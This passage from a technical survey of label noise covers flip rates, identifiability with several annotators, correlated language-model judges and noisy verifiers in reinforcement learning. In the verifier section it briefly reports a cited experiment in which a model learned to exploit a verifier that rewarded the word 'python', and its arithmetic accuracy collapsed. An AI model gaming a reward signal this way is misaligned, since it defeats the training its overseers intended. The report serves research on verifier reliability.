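All the signal lies between 0.10 and 0.12, and the right cut-off is 0.11. The learner answers "true" every time if the cut-off is below 0.10, and "false" every time if it is above 0.12. The cut-off must therefore be correct to within 0.01 even when every statement has a definite answer. If the classes overlap, it must be more precise, because a cut-off of 0.115 corresponds to η = 0.75.

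A supervisor with 51% accuracy and symmetric errors gives an equally small gap, labelling false statements "true" with probability 0.49 and true statements "true" with probability 0.51. The cut-off is then known to be 1/2, whereas here the learner has to find it first. Once it has, about 4,000 labels of a single statement are enough to put the expected share of "true" labels two standard errors from the cut-off. With the symmetric supervisor, the learner needs about 10,000, because labels vary most when both answers are equally likely.

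There are several ways to find the cut-off:

- **Checking a sample.** Someone who knows the right answers can measure ρ1 and ρ0 directly. To get the cut-off to within 0.01 at two standard errors takes about 2,000 true statements and 2,000 false ones.
- **Using the noisy base rate.** If half the statements are true, this is exactly 0.11. If every statement has a definite answer, it also works for other proportions, since 0.10 + 0.02p always lies between 0.10 and 0.12. But if only 5% of statements are true, it is 0.101, which leaves a margin of 0.001.
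- **Using the extremes.** Suppose the learner has 50 groups of true statements and 50 groups of false ones, with 1,000 labels in each group. Sampling error alone would typically stretch the observed range to about 0.08–0.14. The midpoint would still be close to 0.11, but the signal would look three times as strong as it is.

Loss correction needs both rates and also becomes unstable. Dividing by 0.02 turns the zero-one loss into values between −44 and 45.

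The assumption of constant rates has to hold just as precisely. If the supervisor accepted 13% of false statements on one topic, false statements on that topic would get the label "true" more often than true statements on other topics do. No single cut-off could then separate true statements from false ones.

### Noisy verifiers in reinforcement learning

Researchers now use the same two rates to describe the automatic checkers used to train language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to a problem, a program called a verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. Verifiers make mistakes. For example, software tests can miss a bug, and an answer checker can reject "0.5" because the reference answer is "1/2". Here ρ0 is the false-positive rate, the fraction of wrong answers that pass,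 and ρ1 is the false-negative rate, the fraction of correct answers that fail.

A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each reward with the average reward for the same problem. Correct answers earn 1 − ρ1 on average and wrong ones earn ρ0, so they differ by

J = 1 − ρ0 − ρ1.

Comparing the average rewards of correct and wrong answers makes a cut-off unnecessary. With flip rates of 0.6 for correct answers and 0.2 for wrong ones, a verifier rejects most correct answers, but they still earn 0.4 on average while wrong ones earn 0.2, so training favours the correct ones.

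Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, tested whether the sign of J determines the outcome. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the verifier's verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt. The table gives averages over five runs.

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Solved after training |
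|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The model improved when J was positive, barely changed when J was zero, and collapsed when J was slightly negative.

The two rows with J = 0.3 differ because GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Rewards vary less when a verifier rejects nearly everything, so the same gap is larger after the division. On a problem the model fails 87% of the time, the equation Rad and colleagues derive predicts that the model learns more than twice as fast with false negatives alone as with false positives alone. They instead connect the difference between the rows to convergence late in training, but their formula for that stage favours the verifier with no false negatives, which did worse.

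Rad and colleagues' theory also predicts that noise with positive J slows learning without lowering the final accuracy. Their experiment ended after 1,410 updates, too early to test this. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that noise does lower the final accuracy when training includes the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. Rad and colleagues left this penalty out of their experiment.

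Loss correction has a counterpart in reinforcement learning. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, replace each noisy reward R̃ with (R̃ − ρ0)/(1 − ρ0 − ρ1), whose expected value is the clean reward. GRPO's normalization would cancel this correction, because subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation undoes any shift or rescaling, so they skip that step and use the corrected values directly. In their tests, the method still worked well when they underestimated the flip rates but got worse when they overestimated them, which made the denominator too small.

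All of this assumes that the verifier's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies and find that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to trigger may ruin it. In one experiment they cite, the verifier wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy on arithmetic problems fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier.

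## Flip rates that depend on the input

People mislabel blurred photographs more often than sharp ones, and doctors misdiagnose unusual cases more often than typical ones. Symmetric and class-conditional noise exclude this because they give all inputs with the same true label the same flip rates. Instance-dependent noise allows it, but whether the noisy labels still determine the true labelling then depends on how the rates vary.

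### When both classes share the rate

In the most favourable case, the flip rate changes from input to input but is the same for both classes and always below one half. If f(x) is this shared rate, the formula for the noisy class probability becomes

η̃(x) = f(x) + (1 − 2f(x)) η(x),

η̃(x) − 1/2 = (1 − 2f(x)) (η(x) − 1/2).

The factor 1 − 2f(x) is positive at every input, so η̃(x) and η(x) are on the same side of one half. Menon and colleagues conclude that the Bayes-optimal classifier is the same for clean and noisy labels. The argument for symmetric noise still applies because it involves only one input at a time.

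Suppose a clinic gets 5% of its diagnoses wrong for a typical list of symptoms and 45% wrong for an unusual one, and patients with either list have an 80% probability of influenza. The clinic diagnoses influenza with probability 0.77 for the typical list and 0.53 for the unusual one, so the majority diagnosis is the more probable illness for both.

As before, a weaker signal makes small fitting errors more costly. A wrong prediction at x adds (1 − 2f(x)) times as much excess error on noisy labels as on clean ones. If ρmax is the highest flip rate at any input, then

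clean excess error ≤ noisy excess error / (1 − 2ρmax).

For this clinic the divisor is 0.1, so a learner that is one point worse than the best possible on noisy labels could be ten points worse on clean ones.

Decision thresholds other than one half are harder to correct than under symmetric noise, because the correction differs between inputs. A doctor who treats anyone whose probability of influenza is above 20% would need a threshold on the noisy-label probability of 23% for the typical list and 47% for the unusual one.

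Noisy probabilities can also rank patients in the wrong order. A patient with unusual symptoms and a 90% probability of influenza has a noisy probability of 0.54, and so ranks below a patient with typical symptoms and a 60% probability, whose noisy probability is 0.59.

The result also needs a flexible learner. Noisy labels in effect give each input a weight of 1 − 2f(x), so a learner with few classifiers to choose from will favour mistakes on the inputs with the most noise. Suppose it must choose between two rules for questions with definite answers. The first rule is wrong on 10% of inputs, none of which have noisy labels. The second is wrong on 15%, all with a flip rate of 0.4. These mistakes raise disagreement with the noisy labels by 10 points for the first rule but only 0.15 × 0.2 = 3 points for the second, so the learner picks the second. Menon and colleagues cite an earlier theorem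 that the chosen rule's clean error is at most the best rule's clean error divided by 1 − 2ρmax. So if some rule in the family makes no mistakes, the learner still finds a perfect one.

### Noise that peaks at the decision boundary

Annotators tend to make the most mistakes where the classes are hardest to tell apart. Menon and colleagues call noise boundary-consistent if both flip rates are highest where η is one half and fall as η approaches 0 or 1, though the two rates may differ. They prove that the noisy ranking is still correct if ρ1 − ρ0 never increases as η rises, which is always true when the two rates are equal.

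Without that condition the ranking can fail. Suppose one input has η = 0.5, ρ1 = 0.1 and ρ0 = 0.5, and another has η = 0.6, ρ1 = 0.1 and ρ0 = 0. The noisy probabilities are 0.70 and 0.54, so the input that is less likely to be positive ranks higher.

They tested boundary noise on handwritten digits. They removed the images closest to the boundary, so that a linear classifier could separate the two digits perfectly, and then flipped training labels with a probability that fell with distance from the boundary. They trained ridge regression, which fits a linear score directly to the labels, and the Isotron, which alternates between adjusting a linear score and fitting a rising curve that converts the score into a probability. The curve can take whatever shape the noise produces, so the Isotron doesn't need to be given the flip rates. The table shows accuracy on clean labels for telling 6 from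 7 in MNIST.

| Training labels flipped | Ridge regression | Isotron |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| 16% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| 30% | 94.5% | 95.7% |
| 39% | 82.6% | 87.7% |
| 45% | 68.7% | 80.9% |

The Isotron helped only when noise was high. On a second dataset, with 44% of labels flipped, its lead was under three points, less than the standard error of its average. Since no flip rate exceeded one half, unlimited data would have been enough to find the right boundary, so the Isotron presumably lost accuracy because the number of examples was limited.

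### When the rate also depends on the class

Suppose 60% of patients with a certain list of symptoms have influenza. For this list, the clinic misses 40% of influenza cases and wrongly diagnoses 10% of the other patients. The noisy class probability is

η̃ = 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.40.

Most patients with these symptoms have influenza, but most of the diagnoses are negative, even though the two flip rates add up to only 0.5. Given the flip rates, a learner could still correct for this by using a cut-off of 0.35 for these symptoms.

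With class-conditional noise, the same cut-off applies to every input, and a learner can find it from anchor points or from the class frequencies. When flip rates depend on the input, each list of symptoms can have its own cut-off, and an anchor point gives a flip rate only at that point.

### Different truths that fit the same data

Knowing the supervisor's accuracy and the class frequencies isn't enough to fix this, even when every input has a definite label. Suppose there are six equally common types of input. The table shows two possible sets of true labels and how often the supervisor labels each type positive.

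| Type | Labelled positive | First truth | Second truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 80% | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 80% | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 20% | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 20% | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 20% | 0 | 0 |

If the first truth is correct, the supervisor is wrong 80% of the time on types 3 and 4 and 20% of the time on the others. If the second is correct, the supervisor is wrong 80% of the time on types 2 and 5 instead. Either way, the supervisor's accuracy is (4 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2)/6 = 60%, half of the inputs are positive, and the average flip rate is 40% in each class. Yet the two truths disagree on four of the six types. The inputs and noisy labels have exactly the same distribution under both, so collecting more of them can't show which truth is correct.

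Seven other labellings fit just as well. Any of types 1 to 3 could be the negative one, and any of types 4 to 6 the positive one, which makes nine combinations. For each type, the majority label is correct in six of the nine. A learner with no reason to prefer one labelling over another can therefore do no better than follow the majority. It then gets four of the six types right whichever labelling is correct, an accuracy of 67% compared with the supervisor's 60%. Doing better requires a different kind of information, such as independent labels from several supervisors.

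### Relative signal strength

Zhu and colleagues introduce a measure of how much of the clean signal survives at each input. For two classes, the relative signal strength at x is

(η̃(x) − 1/2) / (η(x) − 1/2),

or zero if this ratio is negative. It equals 1 − 2ρ everywhere under symmetric noise and 1 − 2f(x) when the classes share a rate. For the list of symptoms with η = 0.6 and η̃ = 0.40, it is zero.

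The relative signal strength can also exceed 1. If a clinic always records the more likely diagnosis, a list with η = 0.6 gets η̃ = 1, and the ratio is 0.5/0.1 = 5. These diagnoses are wrong for 40% of the patients with that list, but they make the best prediction easier to learn than correct diagnoses would.

With more classes, the measure compares how far each class j trails the leading class in the noisy and the clean probabilities, and takes the smallest ratio:

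minⱼ (max η̃ − η̃ⱼ) / (max η − ηⱼ),

where 0/0 counts as infinite. If the second of three classes is certain to be correct and the noisy probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the ratios for the two wrong classes are 0.3 and 0.5, so the relative signal strength is 0.3. If the noisy labels favour a wrong class, the numerator for that class is zero, and so is the result.

One set of noisy probabilities can be closer to the clean ones than another and still have less relative signal strength. Zhu and colleagues give an example with clean probabilities of 0.05, 0.70 and 0.25. The first supervisor's labels have probabilities of 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05, and the second's have 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30. The second set is much closer to the clean one by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, but its relative signal strength is 0.67, against 0.69 for the first.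 The first set swaps the two less likely classes, which does little harm to a learner that only has to find the most likely one.

### How much error is unavoidable

Let ε be the largest share of inputs that may have a relative signal strength of κ or less, where κ is some small positive number. Zhu and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee an excess error below

ε(K − 1)/K

across all problems with K classes that meet this description. For two classes this is the ε/2 given earlier, and for ten it is 0.9ε.

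To see why, suppose a single input accounts for a share ε of the data. The supervisor always assigns it to class 1, but its true class could be any of the K. The labels are the same whichever class is true, so the learner can only guess, and a random guess is wrong with probability (K − 1)/K. The part of the bound that shrinks with more data is of order 1/(κ√n), where n is the number of examples, so if κ is halved, the learner needs four times as many examples to keep this part the same size.

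They also show that a learner that ignores the noise comes close to this limit. For any classifier and any positive κ,

clean excess error ≤ share of inputs with strength κ or less + noisy excess error / κ.

The first term allows for a mistake on every input with a weak or misleading signal. On the remaining inputs, a prediction's clean excess error is at most 1/κ times its noisy excess error. As the amount of data grows, the second term vanishes for a learner that can represent the noisy-optimal classifier, so its clean excess error is at most ε in the limit.

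This inequality is also often tighter than the ρmax bound. Suppose the clinic's 45% error rate applies to only 1% of patients, and the rate is 5% for everyone else. The ρmax bound multiplies the noisy excess error by 10 because of that 1%. With κ = 0.8, the new bound is one percentage point plus 1.25 times the noisy excess error.

A gap remains between ε(K − 1)/K and ε. Zhu and colleagues explain that the learner in their lower bound knows which inputs have unreliable labels, while a learner that ignores the noise doesn't. The six-type example shows that this knowledge accounts for the whole difference. In that example, ε is 1/3 because the majority label is wrong for two of the six types. Averaged over the nine possible truths, every learner gets at least 1/3 of the inputs wrong, so its error must be at least 1/3 for at least one truth. The unavoidable error is therefore ε instead of ε/2.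 The same argument works for any misleading share up to one half, provided κ is below 1.

The bounds treat weak signals the same as misleading ones, even though enough data would overcome a weak signal. Zhu and colleagues therefore also consider problems in which few inputs have a signal close to zero. They assume that, for every κ, the share of inputs with signal strength κ or less is at most ε + Cκ^α, where C and α are positive constants. Under this assumption, ε covers only the inputs where the noisy labels favour a wrong class. They estimate that share at no more than 4% for one set of human labels with a 40% error rate. The part of the excess error above ε shrinks roughly as n^(−α/(2 + 2α)). With α = 1 this is n^(−1/4), so halving that part takes 16 times as much data instead of the usual four times.

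### When noise does no harm

If every input has a definite clean label, noise leaves the best classifier unchanged whenever each input's correct label is more common than any single wrong one. Zhu and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient. Their theorem requires it for every class an input might belong to, so that the result holds whatever the true labels are. With two classes, both flip rates must be below one half at every input, but they needn't be equal. With ten classes, the correct label could appear only 11% of the time, as long as each wrong label appeared less often.

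The condition becomes much stricter if noise has to be harmless whatever the clean class probabilities are. Errors must be spread evenly over the wrong classes, as in symmetric noise, and the chance of an error at each input must be the same for every true class. The rate can still differ between inputs. For example, a supervisor might mislabel 10% of sharp photographs and 60% of blurred ones. With three classes, a blurred photograph then gets the correct label 40% of the time and each wrong label 30% of the time, so the noise is harmless.

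The proof considers an input whose most probable classes are tied, since harmless noise must preserve every tie:

1. If all K classes are equally likely, the noisy labels must be equally likely too. No label can therefore attract more errors than it loses.
2. If one class is impossible and the others are equally likely, those others must remain tied. Together with the first step, this means that when the excluded class is the true one, its errors must fall equally on all the others.
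3. Each true class now has a single flip rate into each wrong class. The first step forces these rates to be the same for every true class, because a class with a higher rate would lose more labels than it attracted.
4. The correct label must still be the most common one, so the rate into each wrong class must be below 1/K.

With two classes, the first step alone requires ρ1(x) = ρ0(x), so the shared rate that Menon and colleagues assume is necessary as well as sufficient. If ρ1(x) is even slightly higher than ρ0(x), some η just above one half will produce an η̃ just below one half.

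### Ambiguous inputs

Im and Grigas prove a lower bound that seems to conflict with the favourable result for shared rates. They assume that ρ1(x) + ρ0(x) is at most some ρ < 1 for every input x, and show that no learner can guarantee an excess error below ρ/16, however much noisy data it has. In the abstract they describe this bound as proportional to the average noise rate, but in the theorem ρ is an upper limit on the sum of the two flip rates at any input.

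The proof uses three inputs. One is always positive and one is always negative, so there are anchor points for both classes. The third is ambiguous, and the learner has to work out which class is more likely. With ρ = 0.4, there are two possibilities:

- The clean probability of a positive is 0.625, and the supervisor flips 20% of positives and no negatives. Then η̃ = 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5.
- The clean probability is 0.375, and the supervisor flips 20% of negatives and no positives. Then η̃ = 0.375 + 0.2 × 0.625 = 0.5.

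The noisy labels are evenly split either way, so the learner has to guess. A wrong guess makes it err on 62.5% of these cases instead of 37.5%.

This doesn't contradict Menon and colleagues, because the supervisor treats the two classes differently at the ambiguous input. If both classes shared a flip rate below one half, the noisy labels could split evenly only if the clean labels did too, and then neither answer would be wrong. Im and Grigas mention shared rates as an exception to their result.

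The example also depends on some inputs having no definite label. If every input had one and the rates always summed to less than one half, the correct label would always be in the majority, and the unavoidable error would be zero. The lower bound of Zhu and colleagues applies even when every clean label is certain, so it concerns a different danger.

Im and Grigas also prove that a learner that ignores the noise has an excess error of at most 3ρ in the long run. They call their upper and lower bounds matching because both are proportional to ρ, but the two differ by a factor of 48. The upper bound is uninformative once ρ reaches 1/3, since no error rate can exceed 100%.

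Their claim that the lower bound still holds under a standard limit on how much data lies near the decision boundary also needs a qualification. As ρ shrinks, the third input moves towards the boundary but keeps a substantial share of the data. A limit that was fixed in advance and allowed less data closer to the boundary would rule this out once ρ was small enough, and the unavoidable error would then fall faster than ρ.

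### Where the errors fall

The careless supervisor and the one who overlooks "not" are equally accurate, but a supervisor's errors can follow an even more harmful pattern. The table compares three supervisors who are 70% accurate on questions with definite answers, assuming each trains a flexible student with unlimited labels.

| How the errors are distributed | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 30% of the labels for every question | 100% |
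| All of the labels for 30% of the questions | 70% |
| 51% of the labels for 59% of the questions | 41% |

The last supervisor does the most damage because most of its errors help mislead the student. The student learns the wrong answer to a question once just over half of the labels for it are wrong, and further errors on that question have no effect.

No pattern of flips can be much worse than this. If the supervisor mislabels a share ν of the data, any classifier's error on noisy labels differs from its error on clean labels by at most ν. The noisy-optimal classifier does at least as well as the Bayes-optimal one on noisy labels, so its error on clean labels exceeds the Bayes-optimal classifier's by at most 2ν.

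Oyen and colleagues tested how much the location of label errors matters. They generated points from up to ten Gaussian classes in two dimensions, with 100 training examples per class, and trained a small neural network on noisy labels. In one version, labels were most likely to be flipped for the points closest to a decision boundary, and in another, for the points farthest from any boundary. Every flipped label was changed to the most plausible wrong class.

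Flips far from the boundary were the most harmful and clearly lowered accuracy even when only 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong. With ten classes, learning can in theory tolerate up to 90% errors if they are spread evenly, and up to 50% if each class's errors all go to one other class. In another test, every point was equally likely to be flipped, and only the choice of wrong label depended on the input. The results were indistinguishable from those for class-conditional noise, which suggests that the harm comes from variation in the flip rate.

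Oyen and colleagues conclude from this that the worst noise targets the inputs whose class is clearest. This is true for noise that flips most of the labels wherever it occurs, but not for all noise. Suppose the clean labels at an input are split 55% to 45%. Changing slightly more than 5% of all its labels from the majority class to the other one reverses the majority and lowers the learner's accuracy there by 10 points. At an input whose label is certain, changing slightly more than 50% lowers accuracy by 100 points. In both cases, accuracy falls by about two points for each 1% of labels changed. Near the boundary between the classes, however, the damage reaches its limit after fewer flips, and further flips do no more harm.

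They then used CIFAR-10 photographs to compare class-conditional noise with noise that depended on the image. For the image-dependent noise, they estimated how typical each photograph was of its class from a measure of visual similarity, and gave the most typical ones the highest chance of a flip. In the results below, each image's label can flip to only one wrong class. CleanLab removes examples that look mislabelled, and MixUp trains on blends of pairs of images and their labels.

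| Method | Noise depends on | 20% wrong | 40% wrong | 60% wrong | 80% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | class | 78.2% | 58.9% | 35.3% | 15.1% |
| No correction | image | 76.9% | 59.9% | 35.9% | 16.8% |
| CleanLab | class | 88.4% | 83.4% | 21.7% | 4.5% |
| CleanLab | image | 88.6% | 82.5% | 32.1% | 22.1% |
| MixUp | class | 90.6% | 77.8% | 12.3% | 5.2% |
| MixUp | image | 88.7% | 76.1% | 41.8% | 11.0% |

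At 20% and 40% noise, the type of noise changed the results by at most two points, far less than with the Gaussian classes. One likely reason is that visual similarity only roughly indicates how clear a photograph's class is, so the flips didn't concentrate on the clearest cases as intended.

The larger difference appears at 60% noise. With class-conditional noise, every photograph passes the 50% threshold together, so the accuracy of CleanLab and MixUp drops sharply between 40% and 60%. When the rate depends on the image, some photographs are still below the threshold when the average rate is 60%, and others are already above it when the average is 40%. Accuracy then falls more gradually, and the average error rate is less useful for predicting which labels a student will get right.

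## Extra information that makes the true labelling identifiable

When flip rates vary freely with the input, one noisy label per input does not determine the clean class probability η, even with unlimited data. Liu and colleagues give an example with a noisy probability of 0.7. The input may be positive with certainty and have a flip rate of 0.3. Or it may have η = 0.7, ρ1 = 0.1 and ρ0 = 0.233, since 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.233 × 0.3 = 0.7. The positive class is more probable in both cases, so confusing them would not harm a classifier. But η = 0.4 with ρ1 = 0.1 and ρ0 = 0.567 also gives 0.7, and then the most probable clean label is negative.

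### Three labels for the same input

Liu and colleagues prove that three noisy labels per input are necessary and sufficient to identify the flip rates at that input, up to swapping the classes. The noisy labels must have the same flip rates and be independent given the input and its clean label. They must also carry some information about the clean label, which with two classes means that ρ1 + ρ0 is not 1. The clean label must have at least two possible values at that input.

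At the clinic that misled its learner in the previous section, 60% of patients with one list of symptoms have influenza. The clinic misses 40% of these cases and wrongly diagnoses influenza in 10% of the other patients. Suppose three doctors with these error rates examine each patient independently. The table compares the expected results for 1,000 patients with those of a rival explanation, in which 40% have influenza and the doctors miss 30% of cases and wrongly diagnose influenza in 20% of the other patients.

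| Positive diagnoses per patient | 60% have influenza | 40% have influenza |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 130 | 142 |
| 2 | 270 | 234 |
| 1 | 270 | 306 |
| 0 | 330 | 318 |

The third doctor's diagnoses distinguish the two explanations. With only two doctors, both explanations would predict 220 patients with two positive diagnoses, 360 with one and 420 with none.

The learner needs three labels per patient because it has three unknowns to find, η, ρ1 and ρ0. One label per patient gives one equation, for the share of positives. A second label adds an equation for the share of patients with two positives, and a third adds one for the share with three.

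The equations have a simple solution. Let J = 1 − ρ0 − ρ1, as for the verifiers, and subtract the average η̃ from each label. The average product of two labels of the same patient is then

c₂ = η(1 − η)J²,

and the average product of three is

c₃ = η(1 − η)(1 − 2η)J³.

Dividing c₃² by c₂³ removes J and leaves (1 − 2η)²/(η(1 − η)). For the clinic, c₂ = 0.06 and c₃ = −0.006, so the ratio is 1/6 and η is either 0.6 or 0.4. If η = 0.6, then J = 0.5 and the flip rates are 0.4 and 0.1. If η = 0.4, then J = −0.5, and the doctors miss 90% of influenza cases and wrongly diagnose influenza in 60% of other patients. This second solution is the swap that the theorem allows. Assuming that the two flip rates sum to less than 1 rules it out and leaves the correct solution, η = 0.6, in which most of these patients have influenza.

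For more classes, the proof relies on a theorem Joseph Kruskal published in 1977. It concerns a hidden variable with K possible values and p observations that are independent given that value. Each observation has a table with one row per hidden value, listing the probability of each possible outcome given that value. The table's Kruskal rank is the largest number k such that every set of k rows is linearly independent. If the p ranks add up to at least 2K + p − 1, the observations determine all the probabilities, up to renaming the hidden values.

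Here the hidden variable is the clean label, and each informative noisy label has rank K. Three labels give a total rank of 3K, which meets the required 2K + 2 whenever K is at least 2, but two labels give 2K, one short of the required 2K + 1. Missing this threshold doesn't prove that identification is impossible, so Liu and colleagues also construct pairs of explanations that two labels cannot distinguish.

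*Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2023) requires a higher number, 2K − 1 labels per input, which is 3 for two classes but 19 for ten and 1,999 for a thousand. The number is higher because the paper doesn't assume linearly independent rows. That assumption fails if, for example, a supervisor labels rabbits exactly like an even mixture of cats and dogs. Even 2K − 1 labels aren't enough if a supervisor labels two classes identically, because no number of labels can then separate them.

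Even when the true labelling is identifiable, recovering it may also take a very large sample, because c₃ shrinks with the cube of J. If η = 0.6 and both flip rates are 0.49, the learner would need about 400 billion triples to put its estimate of c₃ two standard errors from zero. If it knew that the classes shared a flip rate below one half, it could tell which class is more common from about 250,000 single labels.

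### Questions with definite answers

The theorem does not cover inputs with only one possible clean label, so it does not cover any question with a definite answer. As with the whale statement, no number of labels is enough to distinguish a true statement that the supervisor gets right 70% of the time from a false one that the supervisor gets right 30% of the time. With only one possible clean label, K is 1 in Kruskal's condition, which then requires a total rank of 4, but three labels give a total of only 3.

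As before, assuming only that the flip rates sum to less than 1 doesn't help. The learner has to assume that the applicable rate is below one half, in which case the majority label is already right.

Three labels become useful again if the flip rates are constant across a group that includes both true and false statements. The group then replaces the list of symptoms, and η is the share of true statements in it. Suppose that 60% of the statements on a topic are true and that three independent supervisors have the same flip rates as the doctors. Once the learner has found these rates, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a statement is true, which is 96% if it has two "true" labels, 64% if it has one and 12% if it has none. A majority vote would reject every statement with one "true" label, although most of them are true.

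Two supervisors are enough if there are two groups of examples with different shares of positives. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, adapt this result from Hui and Walter's 1980 work on diagnostic tests. In each group, the learner observes how often the first supervisor answers "positive", how often the second does, and how often both do. This gives six numbers for six unknowns, namely two flip rates per supervisor and one share of positives per group. The supervisors must err independently, keep the same flip rates in both groups, and be more likely to answer "positive" for positives than for negatives. Hanada and Futami form the groups from a classifier's scores, which needn't be accurate as long as the groups' shares of positives differ.

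### Supervisors who make the same mistakes

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. A deterministic model that labels the same statement three times gives the same answer each time. The calculation above would then give flip rates of zero because the labels always agree, even for the supervisor who overlooks "not". *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) reports a similar pattern in noise that varies between runs. Over ten rounds of corruption, uniform noise was not concentrated on particular inputs, while noise from a language model repeatedly affected the same ones.

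Using different models only partly solves this. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine language models judging the same items. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) finds an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, and a stronger one among the most accurate.

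If n judges have an average correlation of c, they are equivalent to about n/(1 + (n − 1)c) independent judges. This gives 2.2 for the nine judges and 3.5 for the ten. A value above 3 doesn't satisfy the three-label theorem, because it describes how much an average of the votes fluctuates, while the theorem requires three labels whose errors are independent. When all the judges share a mistake, their agreement is strong evidence for the wrong answer.

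Labels from several annotators can still reveal some inputs with irregular flip rates. Nguyen, Ibrahim and Fu (2024), in *Noisy Label Learning with Instance-Dependent Outliers*, assume that each annotator has constant flip rates on most inputs, while a minority of inputs, the outliers, have their own rates. A single annotator's labels aren't enough to identify the outliers, because a flexible classifier can fit every noisy label probability under the assumption that no labels were flipped.

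With two classes and three annotators, each input has three noisy probabilities, which are the coordinates of a point in space. The ordinary inputs all lie on a straight line, because each of their probabilities rises linearly with η. An outlier that confuses only one annotator generally lies off the line. Nguyen, Ibrahim and Fu prove that a learner can identify the outliers and the clean classifier if it has enough data and a good upper estimate of the number of outliers. One version of the theorem also requires near-anchor points and, for each class, an annotator who rarely applies that label wrongly. Another version replaces these two requirements with a weaker condition on how widely the clean probabilities are spread.

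The method cannot detect an outlier that lies on the line. If all three annotators treat a false statement exactly as they treat true ones, its point coincides with that of a true statement.

### Upper limits on the flip rates

A learner can sometimes identify the correct label of an input from a single noisy probability if it knows how high the flip rates can go. Suppose that the false-positive rate ρ0(x) never exceeds r. For any input with η(x) at most one half,

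η̃(x) ≤ η(x) + ρ0(x)(1 − η(x)) ≤ (1 + r)/2.

So if η̃(x) is above (1 + r)/2, the most probable clean label is positive. By the same argument, if ρ1(x) never exceeds r and η̃(x) is below (1 − r)/2, the most probable clean label is negative. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2017) use these rules to select reliable training examples in *Learning with Bounded Instance- and Label-dependent Label Noise*.

The rule can be stricter than necessary when every question has a definite answer. A false statement then has η̃ = ρ0, which is at most r, so any statement with η̃ above r must be true. Likewise, any statement with η̃ below 1 − r must be false. The table shows which values of η̃ leave the label undecided, and what share of inputs the general rule would settle if η̃ were spread evenly between 0 and 1.

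| Highest flip rate r | Undecided under the general rule | Inputs settled by the general rule | Undecided with definite answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 80% | none |
| 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 50% | only 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 to 0.90 | 20% | 0.20 to 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 to 0.95 | 10% | 0.10 to 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 to 0.995 | 1% | 0.01 to 0.99 |

In the example with six types of input, some flip rates are 0.8 and all the noisy probabilities are 0.2 or 0.8, so even the stricter limits don't determine the true label for any type. If a supervisor always gets certain questions wrong, r is 1 and the rule never applies.

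We also need to know r, an upper bound on ρ0(x). Cheng and colleagues note that ρ0(x) can't exceed η̃(x) when the flip rates sum to less than 1. But η̃(x) can't be used as r, because the condition would become η̃(x) > (1 + η̃(x))/2, which is impossible. They instead use the average η̃ of the input's nearest neighbours, which is only an approximate bound.

The selected examples include no inputs from the undecided range, so training on them alone leaves a gap. To fill it, Cheng and colleagues obtain clean labels for a few randomly chosen inputs and reweight the examples to match the original distribution. They tested this with logistic regression on two overlapping Gaussian classes, a public image dataset and handwritten sixes and eights. Flip rates varied with the input up to a known limit of 0.49 for the Gaussian classes and 0.5 for the others. The table gives average accuracy over 1,000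 trials.

| Training data | Gaussian classes, 3 clean labels | Image dataset, 20 clean labels | Digits, 20 clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All noisy examples | 88.6% | 68.7% | 77.7% |
| All noisy examples plus clean labels | 88.7% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| Selected examples | 89.5% | 64.5% | 82.2% |
| Selected examples plus clean labels | 98.4% | 75.6% | 83.2% |
| Clean examples only | 99.7% | 83.1% | 98.1% |

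Three clean labels made a large difference for the Gaussian classes once the unreliable examples had been removed, but almost none when added to the full noisy set. On the image dataset, selection without clean labels hurt performance. These tests were fairly mild, because no flip rate exceeded one half.

### Assumptions about how errors arise

Other methods assume that flip rates follow some structure, so that labels of different inputs can stand in for repeated labels of one input. The simplest structure is a cluster. Liu and colleagues describe earlier work that assumes each input has the same clean label and flip rates as its two nearest neighbours, so the neighbours' labels can serve as its second and third labels. In a test they cite, this assumption held for over 99% of inputs when a network trained on clean labels provided the similarity measure, and for roughly 80% or more with weaker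 networks. But if a supervisor mislabels a whole cluster, all three labels agree on the wrong answer.

Input features can also replace labels. If flip rates are constant within a known group, and several features are independent of one another and of the noisy label given the clean label, then each informative feature acts as another noisy label. Liu and colleagues prove that K such features and one noisy label are enough for K classes. If the groups are unknown, their theorem requires 2GK − 1 features for G groups, or 19 for two classes and five groups.

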